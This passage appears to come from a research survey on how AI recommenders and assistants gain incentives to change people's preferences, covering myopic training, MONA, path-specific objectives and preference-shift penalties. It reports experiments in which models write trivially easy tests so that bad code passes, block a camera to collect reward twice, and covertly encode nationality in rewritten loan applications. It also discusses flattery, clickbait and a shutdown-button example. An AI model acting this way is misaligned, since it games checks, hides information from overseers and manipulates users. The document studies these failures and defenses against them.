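The proof compares a one-time loss with a recurring gain. The agent takes a fixed number of steps to reach the influenced state and loses a fixed amount C in doing so. If it then gains g per step on average, it is ahead after roughly C/g steps. With a loss of 1,000 points and a gain of 1 point per step, influence becomes worthwhile after about 1,000 steps. The loss doesn't affect the long-run average, because a fixed amount spread over ever more steps shrinks to zero.

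The theorem doesn't show that any real planning horizon is long enough. It also assumes that the change is permanent. Bob's conversion isn't permanent, but converting him pays off in the long run for the same reason. The condition is still disturbingly easy to meet in one respect, because it doesn't require the person to like being influenced.

Carroll and colleagues show this with another example. A person with natural preferences gives 5 points to a step in which the agent does nothing and 0 to a step in which it influences them. With influenced preferences, the same person gives 25 and 20. Both sets of preferences favour doing nothing by 5 points. Yet an agent that plans at least two steps ahead under the real-time objective influences the person at every step except the last, because the 20 points an influenced person gives to being influenced exceed the 5 they would naturally give to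 the agent doing nothing. A myopic agent would do nothing, as the person wants.

### Clickbait

Myopic agents do worse with clickbait. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a misleading headline earns a recommender more reward at first but disillusions the user and lowers later rewards, so a recommender that considers only immediate reward would choose it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trusting reader clicks on clickbait with probability 0.6 and on honest news with probability 0.4. After seeing clickbait, the reader clicks on news with probability 0.1 and on more clickbait even less often. A myopic recommender, which plans only one step ahead, shows the trusting reader clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news gets an expected 0.7 clicks, while news twice gets 0.8. The myopic recommender therefore disillusions the reader, and its strategy is also a poor way to get clicks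 in the long term.

The best two-step plan is to show news and then clickbait, which earns 1.0. The far-sighted agent in Carroll and colleagues' version also shows news until the last step and then clickbait, because the consequences of the clickbait come after that step. An agent that replans at every step, always looking at least two steps ahead, keeps postponing the clickbait and shows only news.

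Planning further ahead helps here because the harm eventually lowers the score. If the recommender scored everything by the reader's initial preferences, it would show clickbait at every step no matter how far ahead it planned, because the disillusioned reader's opinion would never affect the score.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that it tested the idea successfully. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover how to form addictive habits, which takes more than one step. Addiction may also never lower the recommender's reward, since an addicted viewer keeps watching. They present this as hypothetical and leave open whether recommenders in use discover such strategies.

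Chatbots trained on ratings of single replies have the clickbait problem too. A model can infer a user's opinions from a message and tailor its reply to them within one step. Carroll and colleagues classify this flattery as influence that a myopic objective can reward.

### Far-sighted training of short-sighted learners

So far, the horizon has been a number the designer chooses. Krueger and colleagues show that a learner with a nominal horizon of one can still behave as if it planned ahead. They call an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward function stays the same.

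They test for this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the learner half a point more now but one point less at the next step. The learner is supposed to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperating stands for any way of giving up reward now to get more later, such as changing readers today so that they click more tomorrow.

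Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the top 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but when populations were large and selection was frequent, the learners often cooperated.

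One reason is that selection can operate over a longer period than the learners do. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with another outer method, which maximized total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than 1.

That can't explain why population-based training also produced cooperation at T = 1. A learner's reward at each step depends partly on its previous move. A habitual cooperator typically earns 0 per step, because it also cooperated on the previous step, while a habitual defector earns −1/2. Selecting learners on a single step's reward can therefore favour cooperators, even though each would earn more at that step by defecting.

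The same correlation can mislead a single learner, even without a population. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with a horizon of one, and 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. Some kept cooperating in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. This happened only when the agent started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and began as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. The result shows that setting the horizon to one doesn't guarantee defection, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary Q-learning would fail.

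A second test gave similar results for prediction. The learner has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is zero for each. Guessing more than 0.5 for the second number makes that guess worse but makes the first number easier to predict at the next step. Plain learners again passed, but learners under population-based training often gave up present accuracy to make future numbers easier to predict.

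### Swapping the users

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates now improves the next step for whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer rewards it for cooperating. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating.

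The researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article raises that user type's interest in the topic. It also makes users of that type more likely to return, by an amount proportional to their interest in the article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a user will choose. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without a selection procedure that copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

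Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps. The recommenders under selection caused less change than the others at low accuracy, and more only once their accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can exploit the effect.

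This is close to Russell's worry that algorithms will make people more predictable, since the researchers selected recommenders for predicting users correctly. But the researchers built shifting interests into the simulation, so users' interests would have shifted without selection as well, and the evidence concerns what selection adds. They call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality, and the pattern held only when the user types were about equally common at first and the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

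In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the rate or extent of the shift under selection, and it mainly hindered learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the user populations drift apart, so the best recommendations for one copy may be wrong for another. Real audiences also differ, which makes this a serious limitation.

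The same applies when people do the selecting. Suppose a company trains ten myopic recommenders, tries each on a group of users for three months, and keeps the one with the most clicks. The company is running a slow outer loop by hand. If one version happened to make its users easier to please, the company would tend to keep it. The effective horizon then includes the three months of the trial, although no recommender planned beyond the next click.

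### Long-term metrics

A recommender can also get a long horizon from the quantity it predicts. In 2016, YouTube recommended videos by their expected effect on watch time over a whole session. Session watch time depends on what the viewer does next and on what the system recommends next, so picking the video with the highest prediction takes later steps into account, even though the system makes only one choice and does no planning.

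Carroll and colleagues show that repeated retraining turns this into ordinary far-sighted reinforcement learning. The two-post recommender from earlier illustrates how. Its first political post makes a neutral reader a partisan, which raises the chance of a click on the next one from 0.3 to 0.8. Suppose the recommender always picks the post with the most predicted clicks from now until the end of the session, and the company retrains the predictor on new data after each version:

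1. The first version shows news twice, apart from an occasional random post. Sessions that begin with news earn 0.8 clicks, and those that begin with a political post earn 0.7. The data also show that partisans prefer political posts.
2. The second version still begins with news, but shows political posts to any partisans. Sessions that begin with a political post now earn 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 clicks.
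3. The third version begins with a political post for everyone.

Together, the successive versions arrived at the policy that a two-step planner would choose, although none of them planned ahead. Each round of data measures how well the current policy does, and the next version improves on that policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges to the best long-term policy. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest treating the longest period in the metric as the system's effective horizon. A recommender that predicts whether users will still be active in a month would have a one-month horizon, which is long enough to build habits and tastes that bring people back.

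They add that good long-term predictions are hard to make, that audiences change, and that real services filter and reorder recommendations to add variety. How much these factors weaken the incentive is an open question. To show that services already optimize for engagement, they cite a 2023 paper on increasing user retention in a very large short-video service, but this example doesn't show that the service changed what its users wanted.

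### Letting an overseer do the planning

An agent with a horizon of one can't choose a first step for the sake of the tenth, which rules out much of what people want from assistants. *MONA*, the Google DeepMind method that combines one-step optimization with an overseer's approval, tries to get the planning from the overseer. At each step the agent maximizes

r_MONA(s, a) = r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

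where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can learn a first move that helps ten steps later, but only if the overseer can see why it would help.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so that poor code would pass. With MONA, it received the same rewards at each step, but the reward for the code didn't influence how it learned to write tests. It scored lower during training but wrote better code, as measured by separate, high-quality tests.

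A grid-world experiment in *MONA* varied the agent's planning horizon. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the episode. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, while the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended. When approval was less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but it still did so without cheating over a range of horizons. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the basic contrast between ordinary training and MONA and began to test learned approval signals.

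These experiments involve cheating on tests and blocking cameras, and nobody's preferences change in them, but the same reasoning applies to an assistant that might spend several weeks influencing a user to get higher ratings afterwards. The recommender rewarded for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions is a special case of the method, with the environment's own reward removed.

For this to work, approval must not depend on what happens after the action. *MONA* demonstrates this with a model that rewrites loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decides on them. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, so the model could earn reward by covertly conveying it in the rewrite. Under ordinary training, the model learned to do this through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for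 an English one. MONA prevented this as long as the approval came from a language model judging the rewritten application. The signalling returned when the researchers instead based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model went on to make. Basing approval on outcomes brings back the long horizon, much as session watch time does.

An agent trained with MONA can still learn to influence people when the influence is rewarded within a single step. MONA's developers give flattery as an example. If the overseer is the user, soothing the user's worries may win immediate approval. If the overseer works for a company that wants loyal customers, the company may approve of each small step toward making users dependent, and a perfectly myopic agent will learn to take those steps. The developers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it may reduce performance and they consider the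 present risks limited. They also caution that it removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model could still pursue long-term goals it acquired another way.

### Training on whole conversations

A chat assistant that learns from the rating of each reply has a horizon of one reply. Training it to maximize the total rating over a conversation extends the horizon to the whole conversation, and all three effects then apply. The assistant could spend ten messages making Alice feel better about fast food before suggesting any. It could also learn that constant flattery eventually annoys people, and stop flattering them. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may exploit their rewards more in longer interactions, where they can do so over several steps, but leaves this to future work.

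Proposals to reduce flattery disagree about whether ratings should reflect an answer's later consequences. Liang and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to see a simulation of those consequences before they rate an assistant's answer, so that an answer that pleases now and does damage later gets a low rating. As with clickbait, the argument is that a longer view reveals the harm. *MONA* objects that ratings based on outcomes bring back the incentive for multi-step schemes, and favors keeping the short horizon and reducing flattery through better oversight of single answers.

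When preferences can change, the value of hindsight depends on which version of the person judges the outcome. If the Alice who asked for help with her diet saw a simulation of the next three years, she would probably reject the soothing. If the assistant instead has to please Alice after she has lived through those years, she may well give it five stars.

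## Objectives that ignore gains made through changed preferences

An agent that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to change someone's preferences for later gain, but it also can't make long-term plans. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose letting the agent plan as far ahead as needed while leaving out of its score whatever it would gain by changing the person's preferences.

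### Delicate state

One could instead reward the agent for leading people to good preferences and penalize it for leading them to bad ones, but someone would then have to specify which preferences are good. Farquhar and colleagues would rather the agent have no systematic reason to influence preferences, even toward supposedly good ones.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily have bad results. A person's political beliefs may be both.

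Something can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of political views, or it may be unethical to build one into software. Even where a ranking exists, designers may not be able to describe it reliably. A reward may also be unenforceable. For example, if the delicate thing is the program that computes the reward, an agent that alters the program may also escape the penalty for altering it. The law may forbid rewarding a trading program for moving a market price. Designers may also deliberately leave something out of an agent's job, much as judges may have to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

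Leaving preferences out of the reward function isn't enough to protect them. The two-post recommender was rewarded only for clicks, but it still gained by making the reader a partisan.

Removing the agent's reason to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives random fumbling and even being used as a mallet. They also draw a parallel with computer security, where making users type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidents but doesn't stop a vandal. The method is meant for states that, like the puzzle box, are in danger mainly from deliberate interference.

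### Effects along chosen paths

The method builds on a definition of path-specific effects that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave in 2001. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, explains the effect along one path as, roughly, how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if it were transmitted only along that path. In the standard illustration, contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood, and lower it by preventing pregnancy.

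To calculate a path-specific effect, we need a reference action ā and an alternative action a. Influences along the chosen paths respond to a, while influences along all other paths stay as they would have been under ā. The effect is the resulting outcome minus the outcome under ā.

In the two-post example, let ā be showing news twice and a be showing political posts twice. The total effect of choosing a instead of ā is 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3 expected clicks. If the reader's opinion stays where news would have left it, the political posts get only 0.6 expected clicks, so the effect along the paths that avoid the opinion is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

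Farquhar and colleagues turn this into a path-specific objective. They split the state into a robust part S, which the agent may influence for gain, and a delicate part Z. At each decision, the agent assumes that it will follow some policy π later on, and picks the action a with the highest expected value of

U_{π, Z_ā, a},

which is the total reward if it takes action a while Z develops as it would have under ā. This equals the path-specific effect plus a constant, so both rank actions in the same order.

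In the causal diagram, the objective removes the arrows to future values of Z from the agent's actions and from the robust state. Removing the arrows from the robust state prevents the agent from influencing Z indirectly, such as by first making readers loyal and then letting their loyalty change their opinions. No path then runs from the action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

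The procedure has four steps:

1. Forecast how the person's preferences would develop under a default policy.
2. Substitute this forecast for the preferences that the agent's own actions would produce.
3. For each available action, predict everything else on the assumption that the forecast is true, and add up the rewards.
4. Take the action with the highest total, and repeat from whatever state results.

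### The two posts again

Suppose the recommender picks both posts in one decision and the default policy shows news. The forecast is that the reader stays neutral, so showing news twice scores 0.8 and showing political posts twice scores 0.6. The recommender therefore shows news. The table also lists the scores under two other defaults, picking each post by a coin toss and always showing political posts.

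| Posts shown | Actual expected clicks | Score, news default | Score, random default | Score, political default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, news | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| News, political | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Political, news | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Political, political | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.1 |

The best plan opens with news whichever default the designers choose, because the only advantage of opening with politics was its effect on the reader. But under the random and political defaults, the recommender follows the news post with a political one, planning for a partisan reader when the reader will still be neutral. The plan therefore gets 0.7 clicks instead of the forecast 0.95 or 1.2. The recommender avoids this mistake if it chooses the second post separately, after checking that the reader is still neutral.

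### Choosing the substitute

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to fill in the preferences:

- A policy baseline simulates a default policy that the designers trust and uses the preferences that result. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of how people respond.
- A state baseline applies a rule for how preferences usually drift, without simulating any policy. The designers have to know the usual drift.
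- A fixed state keeps preferences as they are when the agent makes its plan. This works if the designers can record the preferences and expect them to change little.

The substitute preferences may depend on what the agent knows when it decides, but not on the action it is evaluating. Otherwise, the agent again has an incentive to change the principal's preferences. If the designers substitute the preferences that the agent's actual behaviour would produce, the objective becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

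With a fixed state, the agent scores its plans by the preferences held at time t. If preferences θ are the delicate state, it sets every later θ equal to θ_t and sums R_{θ_t} over the plan. One example is a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to learn a model of a user's preferences, freeze it and use it to compute the reward. Another is current-RF optimization, in which an agent judges imagined futures by its present reward function.

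With human principals, though, the path-specific version not only scores outcomes by present preferences but also holds θ fixed when predicting what the person will do. Charlie's assistant, for example, could get him to drink more water by frightening him about dehydration. Under the fixed-state objective, the assistant has to assume that Charlie will keep aiming for two units and drinking one, whatever it does to his preferences, so it gains nothing by frightening him.

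The drawback is that the agent plans with predictions its designers have deliberately made false. If they declare a smoker's craving delicate, an assistant for people who want to quit will have no incentive to help the craving fade. A fixed state can also bring back lock-in if nobody updates it. A policy baseline is less rigid because it accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. If Alice would have abandoned her diet under the default policy, the forecast includes that change and the assistant plans for it.

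Choosing a default leaves some questions about the forecast open. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* points out that "if things had been different" is ambiguous about what is different and what follows from it, and compares four readings with different consequences for an agent's design.

### An earlier version and its relatives

The general idea is older. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, credits it to Chris Olah and supplies a formula. Let B be the variable whose influence the agent should ignore and C the outcome it cares about. If d and d′ are probability distributions over actions, then

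v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)), C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

An action A determines B, and a separately drawn action A′ determines everything else. A distribution d is optimal if no d′ makes v_d(d′) greater than v_d(d). The default policy here is the agent's usual behaviour.

This choice has strange results. In Taylor's example, an AI can either shut down at once or make ten paperclips, and making paperclips causes its shutdown button to be pressed. It can also press or destroy the button itself, but those options score lower. If the button is not pressed, the score is the number of paperclips. If it is pressed, shutting down scores 10 and making paperclips scores 0. An AI that always makes paperclips will have its button pressed, so it should have shut down. If it always shuts down, the button will not be pressed, so it should have made paperclips. The only optimal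 behaviour is to do each half the time, which has a modified value of 5. The AI's real score is always 0, because the button is pressed exactly when it makes paperclips. A default policy that the designers fix in advance avoids this circularity, although the agent may still do badly if the forecast is far from the truth.

A commenter on Taylor's post raised another problem. Suppose a coin toss alone determines whether the button is pressed, and the AI sees the result before it acts. The AI should make paperclips if the button will be pressed and staples otherwise. Under Taylor's formula, the AI ignores the coin, because the result it saw is no evidence about the imaginary world in which B is determined. Another commenter thought the AI should ignore it, since the coin matters only through the button. The first replied that an AI should be able to react to signs of a coming shutdown without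 trying to influence the shutdown. Farquhar and colleagues' agent can react, because its forecasts start from the current state, which would include the coin.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests treating the ignored variable as independent of the agent's action. That requires a probability distribution for the variable, so someone still has to decide what would normally happen to it.

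Farquhar and colleagues show that several other proposals also amount to imagining that the agent can't influence some variable. The proposals differ mainly in what they substitute for that variable. One of them, decoupled approval (Uesato et al., 2020), gives the agent feedback on a different action from the one it takes.

| Method | What the agent shouldn't gain by changing | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
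| Counterfactual reward learning | The reward function | What it would have been under a default policy |
| Current-RF optimization | The reward function | The one in place when the agent plans |
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | The preferences recorded earlier |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that issues rewards | Its response to another action drawn from the same policy |
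| Context swapping | The users | The users in another copy of the environment |

Context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, fits this category least well. Learners eventually return to copies they have already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The copies also diverge, whereas a policy baseline makes a new forecast from the current state at each decision. According to Farquhar and colleagues, all methods of this kind are safe only if the protected variable is stable, and earlier work hadn't acknowledged that.

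### What experiments can't measure

The objective needs quantities that experiments often can't supply. With a single step, researchers can work them out by measuring how posts affect opinions and how posts and opinions together affect clicks, then combining the two. Over several steps, though, an action can change something robust that then affects both the rewards and the preferences.

Loyalty could be such a variable. Scoring a political post requires knowing how loyal a reader would be after seeing it, because loyalty affects clicks directly. It also requires knowing how loyal the same reader would have been after the default post, because that loyalty affects the opinions to substitute. Nobody can observe both levels of loyalty in the same reader.

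A hypothetical example shows that this problem is not only practical. Half of all readers become loyal after a news post, and half after a political post. Loyal readers become partisan, and only readers who are both loyal and partisan click on what comes next. Whichever post comes first, half the readers click.

When news is the default, the political post's score depends on which readers each post makes loyal. If both posts win over the same readers, half of them would be loyal after the political post and partisan under the default, so the score is 0.5. If the posts win over opposite halves of the audience, no reader would be both, so the score is 0. Every possible experiment gives the same results in these two cases, so no data can distinguish them. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl on when this problem occurs, and it occurs in their own multi-step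 diagram.

In a simulation, researchers can run the same reader twice with the same random numbers and see both results. With real people, designers have to assume how different hypothetical worlds are related, and sometimes can only find bounds. An inaccurate substitute still removes the incentive to influence preferences, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action, but the agent may choose badly for other reasons.

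In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), Carey describes the same difficulty for a recommender whose reward is the clicks a user would have made after seeing inert posts, meaning posts that don't change the user's preferences. He cites *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) for one set of assumptions that makes it possible to infer those clicks from users' behaviour.

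### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, an agent gets more reward for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path always works but gives a reward of only 1, because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and that person's position is the delicate state. The agent can push the person into a river, which gives no reward in itself but clears the short path.

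To measure the harm, the researchers also calculated each agent's return with a penalty of 11 for barging, which neither agent received in training.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

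The path-specific agent uses a fixed state, so while the person is on the path, it plans as if they will stay there. Barging then has no advantage, because the short way would remain blocked. If the person ends up in the river, perhaps through one of the agent's random actions, the agent updates the fixed state and takes the short way. An agent that never took the short way would score below 0.9 on the penalized measure, since it would sometimes incur the penalty for the accident without getting the ice cream.

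The designers could have penalized barging in this small world, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, but the method is for cases where nobody can write down the penalty. The agent's flexibility is also less appealing when it applies to changed preferences. A recommender that accidentally made a reader partisan would cater to the reader's new preferences from then on and wouldn't try to undo the change.

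### Slower drift in a simulated news service

For the second experiment, the researchers used the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate and users' loyalty, which determines how often they return, as robust. This reflects the view that a service may win people's loyalty by being good but shouldn't try to influence their interests. Someone who worries about habit-forming apps might treat loyalty as delicate too.

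The incentive to change users came from the procedure that kept copying the best recommenders, so the researchers changed how it scored them. They scored each recommender on how well it would have done if users' interests had followed the substitute.

They tried all three kinds of substitute. The fixed state was users' initial interests. The policy baseline simulated how interests would have changed under random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly stronger at every step.

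Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy didn't fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. Context swapping slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and led to more drift.

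Removing the incentive eliminated the drift that came from selecting recommenders for their effect on the simulated users, but the users' preferences still drifted. These users become more interested in whatever they see, so even completely random recommendations changed their preferences. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows each user the same topics more often.

The experiment also can't show whether the users were better off. In the barging world, the researchers could calculate a return that included the harm. They didn't try to do this for the users, because they don't really know what desirable changes in preferences would look like.

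### Changing people without aiming to

A path-specific agent is indifferent to its effect on preferences, so it does not try to avoid changing them. In the variant of the two-post example where neutral readers already prefer political posts to news, a path-specific recommender shows political posts and the reader becomes a partisan, just as with an ordinary click-maximizer.

Farquhar and colleagues describe this kind of failure themselves. The content that most interests someone, given their current view of the world, might also radicalize them. They call such effects incentivized side effects because the objective rewards the actions that cause them. They leave the problem to future work.

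Derek, the would-be poet, isn't safe either. The agent assumes that his love of poetry will last, because it would have lasted without the agent's influence. It therefore predicts that he will be happy as a poet and encourages him into a life he will hate. The harm comes from the same kind of false prediction that protects Charlie.

How much this matters depends on how stable people's preferences are. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. They argue that most people can think independently while many influences pull them in different directions. They concede that stability is contingent, a matter of degree and hard to prove, although instability can be proved by example.

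The argument from competing pressures is plausible for someone who hears from many sources, but weaker for someone who gets most of their news from one feed, because the pressures no longer compete. The experiment does not support the assumption, because its simulated users were unstable by design. In 2024, Carey still called it an open question when such variables are robust to unintentional influence.

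### When the agent has to imagine an impossible reader

A more technical objection is that the agent may not learn to ignore preferences. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raised this objection to a recommender design by Carey and colleagues. That design predicts clicks from a user's original opinions, which amounts to a fixed-state objective.

Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons. A new player loses to a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon, concludes that the weapon decided the match, and buys it. To stop the matching algorithm from arranging such matches to sell weapons, the designers could have it maximize the purchases it would predict if players still ranked the weapons as they did before the match.

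This works if the algorithm is choosing between an opponent with an ordinary longsword and one with a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns from either match that swords are useful. With the original ranking restored, the algorithm predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashier one.

If the flashy sword is replaced with a flashy mace, losing to it raises the player's opinion of maces but also teaches the player how to use one. To evaluate this match, the algorithm has to predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace but thinking no better of maces than before. Its data contain no such player, so they fit two explanations of mace purchases equally well. The method works if the algorithm attributes the purchases to the changed ranking. If it attributes them to the new skill instead,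 restoring the old ranking doesn't change the predicted purchases, and the algorithm keeps promoting maces.

More data may turn up a few players of this kind, but they will be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it is beautiful. The algorithm would then base its treatment of every player on the artist. In general, they expect the method to fail or become unpredictable whenever the protected variable shares information with another variable the agent is still allowed to use. Opinions and knowledge nearly always share information with such variables.

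A reply below the post, on behalf of the criticized paper, agreed that an agent without a control incentive can still influence a variable as a side effect, which was why the researchers had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive". Armstrong thought the danger was greater because the agent could learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. He seems to be right that these are separate problems. An agent with a perfect model of people would avoid the mace problem but would still radicalize the reader who liked political posts from the start.

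Another commenter gave a case where the method helps. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves after the first one they don't click on. They click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but if they do, they become so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts get an expected 2 clicks, and five cat posts get about 0.97. The method holds the user's original opinions fixed, which lowers the panda posts' score to about 0.66, so the recommender shows cats. The commenter preferred to say the method "suppresses" the incentive rather than removes it, and noted that if every available post changes opinions, opinions will change.

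The same commenter doubted that the required model of original opinions would be easy to build. Carey and colleagues had suggested assuming that posts don't affect each other's clicks, or training the model on users who had each seen only one post. The assumption is false in practice, and training only on those users throws away most of the data, which could make the recommendations much worse.

### Indifference or protection

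Carey's thesis defines side effects separately, in terms of impact incentives. An objective creates an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than some threshold away from where a baseline policy would have left it. A causal diagram allows such an incentive whenever the agent's decision can affect both the variable and the utility, even if the variable has no effect on the utility. Removing preferences from the utility therefore can't rule out an impact incentive on them.

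Carey also warns that whether an influence counts as a side effect or an instrumental goal can depend on what one calls the agent. A whole Q-learning system may have an instrumental control incentive over the next state, but if the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest estimated value, its effect on the next state is a side effect. The physical system is the same in both cases, and any harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to the objective.

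Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the worry is that a recommender will deliberately alter its users' preferences. Users can still discover new interests under this objective. But if politically motivated creators are leading users toward extremism, and the recommender merely passes their videos on, a recommender that is indifferent to preferences has no incentive to stop them. For this case, Carey suggests an impact measure, which is a penalty that grows as users' preferences move away from a baseline. The penalty would give the recommender an incentive to hold the extremist videos back. It would also bring back the recommender's instrumental control incentive over users' preferences, because the recommender could raise its score by keeping them near the baseline.

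## Predicting and penalizing preference shifts in recommender systems

An impact measure like the one Carey suggests requires estimating what users' preferences would become under a new recommender and what they would have been without it. Logs don't record preferences, and trying the recommender on real users could cause the changes the designers want to avoid.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose using simulated users to predict how a recommender will change people's preferences. They train a user model on records of past recommendations and choices, let it interact with the new recommender, and compare the resulting preferences with changes they consider safe.

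### Inferring preferences from choices

At each step, the recommender shows the user a slate, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. Each item is a list of numbers x that describe its features, and the user's preferences θ_t are a list of the same length. The value of an item to the user, which Carroll and colleagues call engagement, is

r(θ_t, x) = θ_t · x,

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

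The logs contain slates and choices but not θ_t, so the researchers assume a choice model that connects them. If s_t(x) is the share of the slate that consists of items of type x, then

P(x | s_t, θ_t) ∝ s_t(x) exp(β θ_t · x).

The number β measures how consistently people follow their preferences. Suppose half of a slate is sport, which the user values at 1, and half is politics, which the user values at 0. With β = 1 the user picks sport 73% of the time, and with β = 4 about 98% of the time.

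The researchers then train a neural network on the logs. From a user's history, the network produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model combines this distribution with the next slate to predict the next choice, and training adjusts the network until these predictions fit users' actual choices. The training data doesn't include preferences, but if preferences change, the network has to track the change to predict later choices well.

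Without a choice model, one could still predict clicks but couldn't infer preferences from them. Someone who picks sport 60% of the time may have a mild preference for it and follow it consistently, or a strong preference and follow it erratically. Carroll and colleagues concede that even with a choice model, different beliefs about preferences can predict the same choices. They point out that the designers of earlier simulations assumed more, because they also specified by hand how preferences change.

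To forecast the effect of a new recommender on a user, the method repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the user's next preferences and likely choices from the history so far.
2. Let the new recommender pick a slate.
3. Draw a choice at random from the predicted choices.
4. Add the slate and the choice to the history.

The researchers repeat this many times and average the possible futures. For users whom the existing recommender has already changed, a variant infers their starting preferences from their later choices and replays their history from the beginning under a different recommender. Either way, a new recommender may produce histories unlike any in the data, so the method works best if the logs come from many different recommenders.

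### Safe shifts

Instead of trying to define bad preference changes, Carroll and colleagues name a few ways preferences might develop that they somewhat trust, which they call safe shifts. They treat large departures from these as a reason to investigate. Since nobody can list every harmless change, the method will flag some harmless ones too.

One safe shift is no change, with preferences staying at θ_0, which the researchers call very crude. The other is the natural preference shift, θ_t^nat. Ideally, this would be how a person's preferences would change if they had access to all content and could process it. No data exist for such a person, so the researchers instead use the preferences the user would develop with a random recommender.

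For a recommender with policy π, the distance from a safe shift is

D(θ^π, θ^safe) = Σ_t E[r(θ_t^π, x_t^π) − r(θ_t^safe, x_t^π)],

where x_t^π is the item the user picks under π. The formula takes the items the user really picks and asks how much less they would be worth to someone with the safe preferences.

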